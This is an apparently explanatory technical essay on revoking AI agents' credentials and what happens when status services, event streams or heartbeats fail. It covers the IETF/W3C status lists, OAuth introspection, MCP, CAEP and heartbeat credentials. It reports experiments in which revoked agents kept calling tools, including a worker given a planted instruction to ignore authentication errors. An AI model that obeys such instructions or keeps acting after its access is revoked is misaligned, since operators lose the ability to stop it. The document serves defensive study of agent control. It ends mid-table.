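The issuer assigns each token a position in a list of bits, and writes that position and the list's web address into the token. A 0 at that position means the token is valid, and a 1 means the issuer has revoked it. A list with two bits per token can also mark a token as suspended. The issuer compresses the list, signs it and publishes it. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kB at one bit each, and much less after compression if few of them are revoked. Mozilla needed filters to shrink its data because certificates do not carry such a position.

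The verifier first checks the token's signature and expiry time, and normally stops if either check fails. It then downloads the list or uses a stored copy, verifies the issuer's signature on the list, and reads the bit at the token's position. Because the list is signed, a content delivery network can host it. The issuer doesn't learn which token the verifier is checking.

The format has a field for each of the two time limits described above. The "ttl" (time to live) field gives the number of seconds a verifier may keep a copy of the list before it should fetch a new one. The "exp" field gives the time after which the verifier must not rely on the list. Looker and colleagues recommend that issuers include both fields but do not require either.

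Their sample list is a poor guide to choosing these values. Its "ttl" is 43,200 seconds (12 hours), which is too long for most access tokens, since a one-hour token would expire before the verifier fetched the next list. Its "exp" is 604,800,000 seconds after the list's creation, which is exactly 1,000 weeks, so an issuer that copied it would let verifiers rely on an old list for about 19 years. The intended value may have been one week.

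The delay can also be almost double the "ttl". Suppose an issuer publishes lists at midnight and noon with a "ttl" of 12 hours. A verifier that downloads the midnight list at 11:59 may keep it until 23:59, so it would take nearly 24 hours to notice a revocation made at 00:01. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the "ttl" from the download because this spreads the load on the server. They also allow verifiers to count from the list's creation, which would cut the delay to about 12 hours, and suggest this for critical uses.

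An old list can even cover tokens granted after the verifier downloaded it. Looker and colleagues advise issuers to fill unused positions with the most common status, usually "valid", so a new token's position is already marked as valid. The 50 new sub-agents could then start work during an outage if the verifier's copy of the list had not expired. If a token's position is beyond the end of the list, the verifier must refuse the token.

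The rule for a failed download is weaker. If the verifier cannot complete one of the checks, including fetching the list, it "SHOULD" reject the token. In IETF standards, "SHOULD", unlike "MUST", allows exceptions for a good reason. The standard therefore recommends failing hard, but a verifier with a good reason can fail soft and still comply.

IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) records in its document history that a reviewer, Orie Steele, objected in January 2026 to the "SHOULD" in the rule about positions beyond the end of the list. He asked, "Why not MUST?", and what it would mean to accept a token whose status could not be determined. By June the draft used "MUST" for that case but still used "SHOULD" for the others. His question also applies to a failed download.

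The draft is also unclear about the period after the "ttl" has passed, when the verifier should have a newer list, but before the old one expires. If the download fails during this period, refusing the token and using the old list both seem compatible with the text. The operator would have to choose, and the choice could matter for years if the expiry time is as distant as the one in the sample.

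The IETF approved the format on 4 June 2026. In early November its editors were still preparing the text for publication as an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its standards.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has already finished a similar standard, *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, for verifiable credentials. These are signed statements about a person or organisation, such as a digital driving licence. An agent could carry one as evidence of who it works for. Each list has at least 131,072 positions, so a request for the list reveals little about which credential the verifier is checking.

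When the download fails, the W3C validation procedure stops with an error called STATUS_RETRIEVAL_ERROR, and the software that called it has to decide whether to accept the credential. The W3C's "ttl" field is optional, has no default value, and is in milliseconds, whereas the IETF's is in seconds. A program that confused the two would read a five-minute limit (300,000 milliseconds) as about three and a half days.

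W3C also lets the holder of a credential supply the list, much as a website staples an OCSP reply to its certificate. An agent could then give recent proof of its status to a verifier that had lost contact with the issuer. However, a revoked agent or a thief would present a list from before the revocation that was still valid. The verifier would therefore need its own limit on the list's age, and W3C notes that a verifier may ignore a supplied list if it needs a newer one.

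### API keys in the provider's database

A company that issues API keys normally verifies them too. The agent sends its key with each request, and the company finds the matching record in a database. The record shows whose key it is, what it permits and whether it is still active. To revoke a key, the company changes or deletes the record, and the next lookup shows the change. Richer mentions that an issuer can use the same kind of lookup to answer introspection queries about bare identifiers.

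If the database does not respond, the service can hardly fail soft, because it doesn't know who is calling or what they may do. The service often needs the same database to do the work the agent requested, so refusing the key may cause little extra disruption.

The problem returns when a large provider keeps copies of its records of keys in many places to speed up lookups. A server that cannot reach the main database may still have an old copy of a key's record. An access token would eventually expire, but a static key does not, so if the server uses its old copy until the connection returns, a revoked key will keep working throughout a three-day outage. To prevent this, the provider must set a maximum age for the copies.

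The agent's operator usually cannot see or change that setting. They can learn something about it by revoking a spare key and timing how long it keeps working, but this measures only the normal delay, because the operator cannot cause an outage inside the provider's systems.

### Whether introspection "fails open"

Deochake writes that OAuth introspection "fails open when unreachable", and contrasts this with his own design, which refuses an agent that cannot show recent proof of its authority. If he were right, any operator relying on introspection would have a fail-soft system without having chosen one.

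He cites no source for the statement and did not test it. In his comparisons, the OAuth verifier accepts a one-hour token until it expires, which is true of a verifier that checks tokens locally and never uses introspection. A verifier that queried before every call and refused the agent when no answer came would have almost no exposure window, but it would block legitimate agents during every outage. He also treats the exposure window of the W3C list as unlimited when the verifier is cut off, which is true only if the verifier keeps accepting credentials without a current list.

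Richer's specification does not support the statement either, because it contains no instruction to accept a token when the issuer does not respond. Its nearest rule is that an issuer in doubt should report the token as inactive. That is closer to failing hard, but it applies only when the issuer can reply.

Failing open is mainly an option for signed tokens, because the verifier can still check their signature and expiry time when a query fails. A developer has to write or enable this fallback. Without it, a failed query will normally produce an error, and the agent's call will fail too.

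So introspection can fail open, but the method doesn't require it to. Neither Richer nor Deochake shows how particular server libraries behave by default, so an operator should test the one in use. To do this, the operator can cut the verifier off from the status service, wait for any stored replies to expire, and send a valid token. The test is worth repeating with a slow reply, a server error and a garbled reply, because the software may handle each differently.

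### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol leaves most of these decisions to whoever builds the tool server. If a server uses the optional rules in the protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026), the agent's software must send its token with every HTTP request. The server must validate the token and confirm that it was issued for that server. If the token is invalid or expired, the server must return HTTP error 401.

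The specification refers developers to OAuth 2.1 for the details of validation. OAuth 2.1 is a revision of OAuth that was still a draft in September 2026 (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*). The protocol's own rules on handling tokens do not mention introspection or revocation, so two tool servers could both follow those rules even if one checked every token with the issuer and the other relied on stored replies.

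The protocol's table of authorization errors also has no entry for a token whose status the server could not check. It lists 401 for a missing or invalid token, 403 for insufficient permissions and 400 for a malformed request. A server that fails hard might therefore return 401 during an outage. The agent's software would then treat the token as invalid and might request a new one, which could interrupt the engineer with a login page and add load to an issuer that was already having problems. The general HTTP code 503 (service temporarily unavailable) would be more accurate and would give the software a reason to wait.

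The Model Context Protocol also forbids a tool server from passing the agent's token to other services. If the server needs a code-hosting site to carry out a request, it must use a separate token there, and the site checks that token itself. A single tool call can then depend on two status services. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, their outages are unrelated, and both verifiers fail hard without storing replies, about 2% of such calls will fail.

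## Sending revocations to verifiers: what happens when the message does not arrive

An issuer can also send each revocation to its verifiers as soon as it happens, much as Google pushes lists of revoked certificates to Chrome. The verifiers then don't need to query the issuer before every tool call, and they can stop an agent within seconds even if its token doesn't expire for hours. But a verifier normally receives no messages about a valid token, so it may not notice when messages stop arriving.

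### Requests to the issuer

An issuer first has to learn that somebody wants to revoke a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the basic request, in which the software that holds a token sends it to the issuer to be cancelled. The issuer replies with HTTP code 200 when it has cancelled the token. If the reply is 503 (temporarily unavailable), the software must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

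The issuer accepts this request only from the software to which it granted the token. An agent that has finished its job can use it to give up its access, but a thief or a misbehaving agent is unlikely to send it, so the operator needs another way to tell the issuer to revoke the token. Issuers must support the request for refresh tokens, but support for access tokens is only recommended. Without that support, an agent can keep using its current access token until it expires.

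An HTTP 200 reply means that the issuer has changed its own records. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the change may reach some servers later than others. A verifier that checks signed tokens locally needs a separate notice from the issuer, and no standard for such notices existed in 2013.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a third party could send to tell an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens. A company's security software could send one when an employee leaves, for example. The issuer must then cancel the employee's refresh tokens and require a new login before granting new ones. Cancelling access tokens is optional, because an issuer may be unable to cancel signed tokens already in use.

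In this draft, the success code, 204, means only that the revocation has begun. The issuer may send a second message when the revocation is complete, but the draft does not require one. The request names a user, so using it to stop a single agent would also log out the engineer and stop every other agent working under her account, unless that agent had its own account. The draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF.

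### Event streams

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has developed a way for issuers to notify verifiers of revocations. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a stream of security events from a transmitter, often the issuer, to a receiver. The receiver may be a verifier or a server that forwards the events to several verifiers.

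*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event for these streams. One reports that the transmitter has revoked a session. Others report a changed password, a laptop that no longer meets a company's security rules, or a new risk level for a user. A revocation event can include the time of the revocation, so the receiver can tell how late the message is. In the specification's sample event, the transmitter created the message 168 seconds after the revocation.

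Either the transmitter pushes each event to the receiver, or the receiver regularly polls the transmitter for new events. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues, 2020) specifies the polling method.

In push delivery, the transmitter gets its acknowledgement before the receiver has blocked anything. Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, tell the receiver to validate the event, store it and immediately reply with HTTP code 202, leaving any further work until afterwards so that the transmitter doesn't have to wait. Once it has replied, the receiver cannot count on the transmitter to send the event again. The receiver may also ignore the event, because security events "are not commands".

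### When no events arrive

A gateway might go for weeks without receiving a revocation, so an hour without one is not suspicious. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that when a stream is quiet, a receiver has difficulty telling normal behaviour from a failure. If the gateway accepts every valid-looking token until it receives a revocation, it fails soft whenever it loses contact, even if nobody chose that rule.

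Contact can also lapse without a network failure. A transmitter may pause a stream and then drop some of the events it was holding, or it may disable the stream and keep no events for later. It must notify the receiver before it pauses or disables the stream. Some transmitters also set an inactivity timeout, after which they may pause, disable or delete the stream. Under push delivery, acknowledging events does not count as activity, so the receiver has to contact the stream's management service to restart the timeout. A gateway that only receives and acknowledges events could therefore lose its stream, and the framework does not require the transmitter to notify it of a deletion.

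The framework's remedy is a test message called a verification event. The receiver requests one and includes a string of its choice, which the transmitter repeats in a message on the stream. A gateway could request a test every minute and refuse all tokens if none has arrived for five minutes.

In the earlier example of a 25-minute outage, this rule would have had the same result as a five-minute limit on stored replies. The agent would have had no access after the 10:00 revocation, but on a morning without a revocation, the same outage would have blocked about 20 minutes of work. Without the rule, the agent could have continued until contact returned at 10:20 and the transmitter delivered the event or, if the event was lost, until the token expired at 10:30. The operator faces the same choice as with live queries, but it now depends on the age of the last test message.

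A test message proves less than a fresh answer about the token. It may arrive before events that are still in the queue, so it does not show that all earlier revocations have been delivered. A transmitter may also accept a receiver's request for events about a particular user and then silently ignore it, in which case the stream would pass every test without carrying any events about that user.

Neither the framework nor its newer companion requires regular tests. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, draft of July 2026) requires both sides to support verification events but sets no frequency for them. Polling makes a loss of contact easier to notice, because the receiver starts each exchange and can see when one fails. An empty reply is evidence that the transmitter is working and has no events waiting. Polling is the framework's default if the receiver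 does not specify a method.

### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft uses this approach in Entra ID, the service that controls access to Microsoft 365. Entra ID sends events to services such as Exchange Online (email) and SharePoint Online (files) when, for example, an administrator disables an account or revokes a user's refresh tokens. When a program presents an access token, the service checks whether it has received a revocation event for that user. If so, it refuses the token and sends the program back to Entra ID.

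Microsoft's documentation says the company first tried shorter token lifetimes, but these made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". Under continuous access evaluation, tokens can last up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour for ordinary access tokens. Microsoft writes that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture". Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (September 2026) quotes the same policy but cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

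Longer-lived tokens make access more stable during an outage. If Entra ID could not issue tokens for three hours, every program using one-hour tokens would lose access before the service returned. If programs instead used 28-hour tokens of evenly spread ages, only about 11% would lose access.

If a revocation event never arrives, the service accepts the token until it expires, so the longest exposure rises from one hour to 28 hours. Microsoft's page on the feature gives a delay of up to 15 minutes for critical events but no rule for a service that has lost contact with Entra ID. Changes to a user's group membership can take up to a day to take effect, so an operator who narrows an agent's permissions by changing group membership may wait much longer than one who revokes its access outright.

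The security company ERNW tested the system from outside. Its blog post *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (Insinuator, 2026) reports that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect supported continuous access evaluation, and only seven of those issued the longer-lived tokens. SharePoint and Teams usually refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW measured each case three times, and none of the tests involved a broken event stream.

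The protection also depends on the program that requests the token. Even from a service that supports the new system, a program can request an ordinary token, which events do not revoke. A thief with a stolen refresh token could do the same, unless the refresh token works only on its owner's device. Outside developers cannot add support to their own services, because Microsoft offers no public interface for it. An agent's access to Outlook might therefore end within minutes, while a third-party tool server keeps accepting the agent's Entra ID token until it expires. Insinuator found that companies worried about the 28-hour limit can return tokens to their usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency in Entra ID.

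### Six stages between revocation and effect

An agent may keep acting even after a revocation event arrives. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers systems in which a receiver passes events on to several gateways, and divides a revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The transmitter has put a signed event in a durable queue |
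| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4 | Every gateway has blocked the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any gateway during a stated period |

Let e be the permission that the operator has revoked, G(e) the set of gateways that might accept it, and W the period of observation. The revocation is complete under this definition:

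Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W).

The definition leaves out C1 to C3, which show progress but not success. Liu, Yu and Zhang prove this with two imagined cases that look identical up to C3. In the first, every gateway blocks the agent. In the second, one gateway never gets the event from its receiver, and a call goes through. Software that monitors only the first four stages must give the same result in both cases. If it reports that the revocation is complete, it is wrong about the second case, and if it doesn't, it fails to certify the first.

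The proof has an exception, because the early stages can be enough if the gateways are known to fail hard. Suppose every gateway refuses tokens once its revocation information is more than five minutes old. Five minutes after the issuer records a revocation, each gateway must either have received it or have stopped accepting the token, so the operator can rely on the elapsed time even without receipts.

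### The 16-host experiment

Liu, Yu and Zhang rented 16 machines from Amazon's cloud service to see the gap in a running system. Eight were gateways, and the others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server) and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the tool calls, and a controller that created the fault. Receiver A passed events to four of the gateways, and receiver B passed them to the other four.

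In each trial, the researchers ended a session in Keycloak, which pushed a signed revocation event to both receivers. They then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call would create a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it. The researchers counted the new files and rows directly, so they did not have to rely on the gateways' reports.

With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked only the connection from receiver B to its gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored the event, but its four gateways continued to accept the revoked permission. They allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways again refused all 225.

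The experiment was repeated 30 times, then another 30 times on a second set of 16 machines, with the same counts every time. The failure rate of 49.78% (112/225) follows from the test layout, in which receiver B served half the gateways. Cutting off one gateway instead of four would have let through about an eighth of the calls. The experiment shows what happens when this connection fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

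Two smaller tests show why a failed revocation is harder to repair once the receiver has acknowledged the event. In one, a receiver acknowledged a pushed event but did not pass it to its gateway. Keycloak correctly recorded the event as delivered, but the gateway allowed all 225 calls. In the other, the second receiver used polling, and its gateway refused every call once the receiver had collected the event. Polling could not have fixed the first case because Keycloak no longer held the acknowledged event for delivery.

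The gap also appeared when Liu, Yu and Zhang replaced their own blocking code with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for access rules, and cut off updates to one of two copies. The copy without updates allowed all 112 calls it received, while the updated copy refused all 113 of its calls.

### Live agents

Liu, Yu and Zhang also tested how an agent reacts to a refusal, which fixed lists of calls do not show. They ran the agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that use Model Context Protocol tools. The agent used OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini and worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. After its first tool call, they revoked its permission and waited for both receivers to verify the event before letting the agent continue.

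When the gateways had received the revocation, 17 of the 20 runs made a total of 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation had reached the receivers but not the relevant gateway, 18 of the 20 runs made a total of 344 further calls. The gateway allowed them all, and they made 145 changes, 66 to files and 79 to databases.

The two totals cannot be compared as rates, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. Agents that met a refusal made fewer than two further calls per run on average, while those that got through made about 19. The model was also weak at the tasks, completing only four of 60 runs, including those with no revocation, but an agent can change files after losing permission even if it fails its task. In an earlier, smaller test with three model-driven roles, one of two planned actions went through in the same way.

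Liu, Yu and Zhang also wrote a monitoring program that tracks all six stages for a fixed list of gateways and calls. They tested it on eight cases they had invented, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated storage by the receiver (C3) as completion was wrong in seven cases, and one that relied on gateway receipts (C4) was wrong in five. The full monitor made no errors. Because the cases were invented, these counts illustrate the kinds of mistake each rule makes but don't measure how often it would make them.

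The monitor also has drawbacks. Recording receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, and its verdict does not cover gateways missing from the list or calls made later. While receipts are missing, Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest that high-impact workflows could pause new calls, check each call live or end the affected part of the task. After comparing failing hard with failing soft in a small local test of a status-service outage, they concluded that the choice depends on the application.

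### Ten mechanisms in a simulation

Liu, Yu and Zhang also simulated ten mechanisms for informing 1,000 gateways of a revocation while an attacker or fault blocked the main route to some of them. To pass, a mechanism had to deliver an explicit revocation to every gateway, leave evidence for an auditor, keep legitimate agents working and stay within limits on messages, data and revoked calls. The table gives the results with 20% of the gateways affected. The two versions of log polling behaved identically under the test's settings, so they share a row.

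| Mechanism | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Push with retries and a status check as fallback | Fail | Reached 80% of gateways; no audit evidence |
| Polling a signed log (two versions) | Pass | Met every requirement |
| Heartbeats passed between gateways | Fail | No explicit revocation or audit evidence; 12 messages per gateway |
| Shared Signals event stream | Fail | Reached 80% of gateways; no audit evidence |
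| Status list | Fail | Reached 80% of gateways; no audit evidence; 750,000 bytes per gateway |
| Credentials that expire after 60 seconds | Fail | No explicit revocation or audit evidence |
| Live check, fail soft | Fail | No explicit revocation or audit evidence; 600 messages per gateway |
| Live check, fail hard | Fail | As for fail soft, plus a 20% loss of legitimate access |
| Push with an independent repair route | Pass | Met every requirement with 8.001 messages per gateway |

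This ranking depends largely on the requirements. A live check and a 60-second credential send no revocation event by design, so they could not have met them, however well they stopped agents. The fail-hard check lost legitimate access in equal proportion to the gateways affected, while the fail-soft check lost none. The paper does not report how many revoked calls either check allowed, so we cannot tell from the simulation whether failing hard was worth the lost access.

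Of the mechanisms that passed, the repair route let through far fewer revoked calls than log polling, with an average of 0.877 per gateway compared with 50.549. The repair route tries to resend the event through other gateways and also gives them a log to read.

With half the gateways affected, though, the repair route failed the test because it sent 9.501 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance. Log polling needed only 6.001. The repair route had been barely within the limit with 20% of gateways affected, and if its message count rises evenly with that percentage, it would exceed the limit at about 22%. But even with half the gateways affected, it let through only 1.663 revoked calls per gateway, about one-thirtieth as many as log polling. An operator who can handle a few extra messages could reasonably prefer it.

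In the other negative result, Liu, Yu and Zhang had expected that scheduling effort by risk, rather than evenly, would reduce harm from revoked agents by at least 30%. They tested this on records of 204 MCPMark runs containing 3,436 tool calls and 921 accepted changes. The risk-based schedule did slightly worse on their main measure of harm, by 0.0875 (95% interval −0.2820 to 0.5341). Because the interval includes zero, the test does not show that risk-based scheduling is worse, but it gives operators no reason to expect less harm.

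## Expiry and heartbeats in place of a status check

An issuer can do without a status service if it grants tokens that last only minutes or seconds and renews them while the agent still has permission. To revoke an agent, the issuer refuses its next renewal request. The verifier checks only the token's signature and expiry time, so losing contact with the issuer cannot lengthen a revoked agent's access. But short-lived tokens still fail hard, as short-lived web certificates do, because a long outage cuts off legitimate agents when their last tokens expire.

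### Leases

Gray and Cheriton worked out this method for shared files in *Leases* (1989), more than 20 years before OAuth 2.0. In their design, workstations keep copies of files from a central server, and each copy comes with a lease of, say, ten seconds. During the lease, the server may not change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can read its copy without contacting the server. If the workstation crashes or loses its network connection, the server waits for the lease to expire and then changes the file.

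An issuer that has lost contact with its verifiers can do much the same. It stops renewing the agent's token and waits one token lifetime, after which every verifier should refuse the agent. The issuer doesn't need receipts from the verifiers. However, Gray and Cheriton assume that a workstation may crash but will otherwise follow the protocol, so they rely on it to stop using an expired lease. An agent following a planted instruction may ignore the deadline, so the verifier has to enforce it.

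In Gray and Cheriton's model, even ten-second leases cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to 10% of what checking on every read would require. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. An agent that makes R calls a second and renews only after a term of t seconds expires needs one renewal for every 1 + Rt calls. At 0.78 calls a second, roughly the rate of each worker in Deochake's experiment, a ten-second term needs about 11% as many messages as a check before every call, and a 40-second term about 3%.

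### The 25-minute outage with three token lifetimes

In the earlier example, a software-maintenance agent received its token at 09:30 and the operator revoked it at 10:00. Suppose now that the gateway checks only signatures and expiry times. The agent can renew its token, except from 09:55 to 10:20, when it cannot reach the issuer.

With a 60-minute token, the agent does not need to renew until shortly before 10:30, so the outage does not affect it. The revocation does not take effect until 10:30.

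If the agent uses a five-minute token and renews it every four minutes, its last successful renewal is at 09:54. That token expires at 09:59, so the agent has already stopped when the operator revokes its permission. If the operator revoked nothing, the agent would lose 21 minutes of work.

With a 40-second token renewed every ten seconds, the agent stops between 09:55:30 and 09:55:40 and loses about 24 and a half minutes.

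| Token lifetime | Renewed every | Longest exposure | Access after 10:00 revocation, no outage | Access after 10:00 revocation, with outage | Work lost to outage, no revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Hour, shortly before expiry | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | None |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | None | 21 minutes |
| 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 to 40 seconds | None | About 24.5 minutes |

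The five-minute token gives almost the same result as a gateway that queries a status service and caches each reply for up to five minutes. An outage of less than a minute would never interrupt an agent using this token, because the agent renews it with at least a minute left. The 40-second token covers outages of only about 30 seconds.

An issuer can also vary the lifetime by permission. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose 60-minute leases for read permission and 20-minute leases for write permission, with no credential outlasting its lease. They have not yet tested how well this works.

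### What renewal depends on

Live checks require the verifier to reach the issuer, while short token lifetimes require the agent to reach it regularly. Short lifetimes usually put less load on the issuer. If a thousand agents each renewed one token every ten seconds, they would send 100 requests a second, compared with about 780 if every call required a live check. Renewing every four minutes would reduce that to about four. After a long outage, though, all thousand agents may try to renew at once.

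The issuer must also check whether each agent still has permission. If the revocation database is down, the issuer faces the same choice between failing hard, by refusing to renew, and failing soft, by renewing anyway. Failing soft is riskier here than at the verifier, which still refuses the token once it expires, because an issuer that renews without checking can keep a revoked agent running for as long as the database is down.

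Some companies renew credentials automatically for their own software. SPIFFE is a framework for giving programs an identity, and SPIRE is software that issues identity certificates and replaces them before they expire. According to Deochake, these certificates typically last an hour, so without another check a revoked program can keep using one for up to that long, as with an ordinary access token. SPIFFE also works best within one organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, notes that identity systems tied to one company's infrastructure do not extend easily to companies that don't share it.

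Expiry, like revocation, does not stop requests that a provider has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that it can also leave the agent with other credentials that it obtained using the expired one. If the agent exchanged its five-minute token at 09:58 for a 60-minute token from a second issuer, it could keep using that issuer's tools until 10:58. To prevent this, the second issuer should not let the new token outlast the old one.

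### Agents that run for weeks

One objection to short lifetimes is that some agents work for much longer. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee with a laptop, accounts and benefits. It calls short-lived tokens tied to a user's session "fundamentally incompatible" with such work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also says that frequently reissuing credentials works poorly for persistent agents, but it cites the OpenID Foundation paper, so it is not independent evidence.

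The difficulty in this example comes mainly from the link to the user's session. If the manager who started the job logs out, the agent can no longer renew its token. The paper proposes giving the agent its own durable identity, which is compatible with short-lived tokens. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the two, with a permanent record of who the agent is and brief, narrow permissions granted under it.

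Renewing a token every four minutes for three weeks would take 7,560 requests, which is a trivial load for an issuer. An agent waiting for somebody to sign a form does not need a token until it resumes work.

Two problems remain. The agent must keep a long-lived secret to renew its tokens, and anyone who steals that secret can renew them too until the issuer revokes the agent's identity. A long job is also likely to run into an outage. An issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 30 minutes in three weeks. If that happened all at once, an agent with five-minute tokens would be unable to work for at least 25 minutes, perhaps halfway through a series of changes that depend on one another.

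The paper also objects that a time limit may be too loose, because agents can do a lot in a short time. It suggests limiting the number of operations instead. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines a lease this way, as a budget of protected actions rather than a deadline, and adds that a system could use both. A budget of 20 calls would stop a revoked agent after at most 20 calls, whether it made them in five seconds or an hour. Without a deadline, though, an agent could make its unused calls weeks later.

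A budget is also harder to enforce without a network connection. A single gateway can keep the count, but if five tool servers each counted separately, the agent could make 20 calls at each. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar error, in which an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two others, and each buys one. To prevent this, the system must check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in a single step. Separate verifiers would therefore need a shared counter, and would have to choose whether to fail hard or soft when it did not respond.

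### How heartbeat credentials work

Deochake's protocol, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, is for agents that start other agents. A sub-agent can use its credential only if it also shows a recent signed message, called a heartbeat, from its parent, the agent that created it. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents soon lose access. The recommended settings are a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum heartbeat age of 30 seconds.

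1. **Keys.** Each agent has an identity key for signing its own requests and a separate key for signing heartbeats. It also has a key from which it derives the identity keys of its sub-agents. A sub-agent's credential contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of its own identifier and its parent's public heartbeat key, which ties it to that parent.
2. **Heartbeat.** The protocol divides time into numbered ten-second intervals called epochs. In each epoch the parent signs a hash of its public heartbeat key and the epoch number, then sends the result to its sub-agents. The message is about 168 bytes long.
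3. **Proof.** When a sub-agent calls a tool, the verifier sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat's epoch number and signature, and returns everything with its credential. A thief cannot reuse an old proof, because the next random number will be different.
4. **Test.** The verifier refuses the call if the heartbeat is more than three epochs old. It also refuses if the parent did not sign the heartbeat, if the credential belongs to a different parent, or if the sub-agent did not sign the reply. For this it needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public heartbeat key.

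The exposure window has a fixed limit:

exposure window ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00 and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. The verifier accepts the heartbeat during the epoch in which it was signed and the next three, so the sub-agents keep their access until 10:00:40. If the operator stops the parent at 10:00:09 instead, they keep their access for another 31 seconds. A sub-agent with the latest heartbeat therefore keeps its access for 30 to 40 seconds after the parent is stopped. If the verifier's clock is a second slow, the maximum is 41 seconds.

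The operator must still be able to stop the parent. If the operator loses contact with a parent that continues to sign heartbeats, the parent's sub-agents will keep running. The parent can depend on heartbeats from above, in a chain that leads up to a trusted root the operator controls, but then any break in the chain stops every agent below the break.

### What the experiments measured

With the recommended settings, Deochake measured an exposure window of 39.2 seconds, against a limit of 40. With a heartbeat every two seconds and a limit of eight seconds, the window was 7.8 seconds. Across five software tasks, the checks added only 0.71% to the total running time, because the language model was far slower than the signature checks.

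In the shutdown experiment described earlier, the workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. This comparison overstates the benefit of the recommended settings, because the heartbeat run used a limit of 20 seconds rather than 40. The workers made about four calls a second in both runs, so they would have made about 160 in a full 40-second window. Heartbeats prevent many more calls over a longer period, since the workers with one-hour tokens could have continued for most of an hour.

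Another test gave a worker a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. The worker made 20 calls after its revocation when the only safeguard was software that filters what the model reads and writes. With heartbeats, the model still attempted ten calls, but the verifier refused them all.

The paper's main result, a 90-fold reduction in the exposure window, comes from dividing the 3,600-second lifetime of an ordinary token by 40 seconds. The reduction is 7.5-fold against a five-minute credential, and there is none against a 40-second token. The paper also reports a 295-fold improvement for stolen credentials, but the verifier refused the thief 13.2 seconds after the revocation, which is a 273-fold improvement on an hour.

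One heartbeat serves all of a parent's sub-agents, while 40-second tokens have to be renewed separately for each one. A parent with 50 sub-agents signs one message every ten seconds, and the issuer does not have to handle 50 renewals. The sub-agents can also keep working while the issuer is unreachable, as long as the parent's heartbeats arrive.

Stopping one agent can stop every agent below it. Deochake built a tree of 49 agents, with one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After he stopped the root, the other 48 lost access within 16.0 seconds, under the 20-second limit. The lowest level lost access as quickly as the highest, which suggests that the verifier checked heartbeats from every level above. The check printed in the paper covers only the direct parent, so on its own it could let a coordinator that had lost access keep signing heartbeats for its workers.

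### False refusals when messages go missing

Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 epochs while the network randomly dropped some heartbeats. When it dropped 10%, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Deochake explains that a sub-agent must miss four heartbeats in a row before a verifier refuses it. But the chance of four misses in a row is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, which is one-fifteenth of the reported rate.

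Four misses in a row cannot explain the other results either. With 5% loss, no sub-agent missed more than three consecutive heartbeats, yet verifiers refused 0.07% of attempts. This is probably because new sub-agents start without a heartbeat, so losing the first one is enough to cause a refusal. If p is the share of heartbeats lost, the average refusal rate over 100 epochs would then be (p + p² + p³ + 97p⁴)/100, which is close to the reported figures.

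| Heartbeats lost | Four misses in a row | Estimate including start-up | Reported false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
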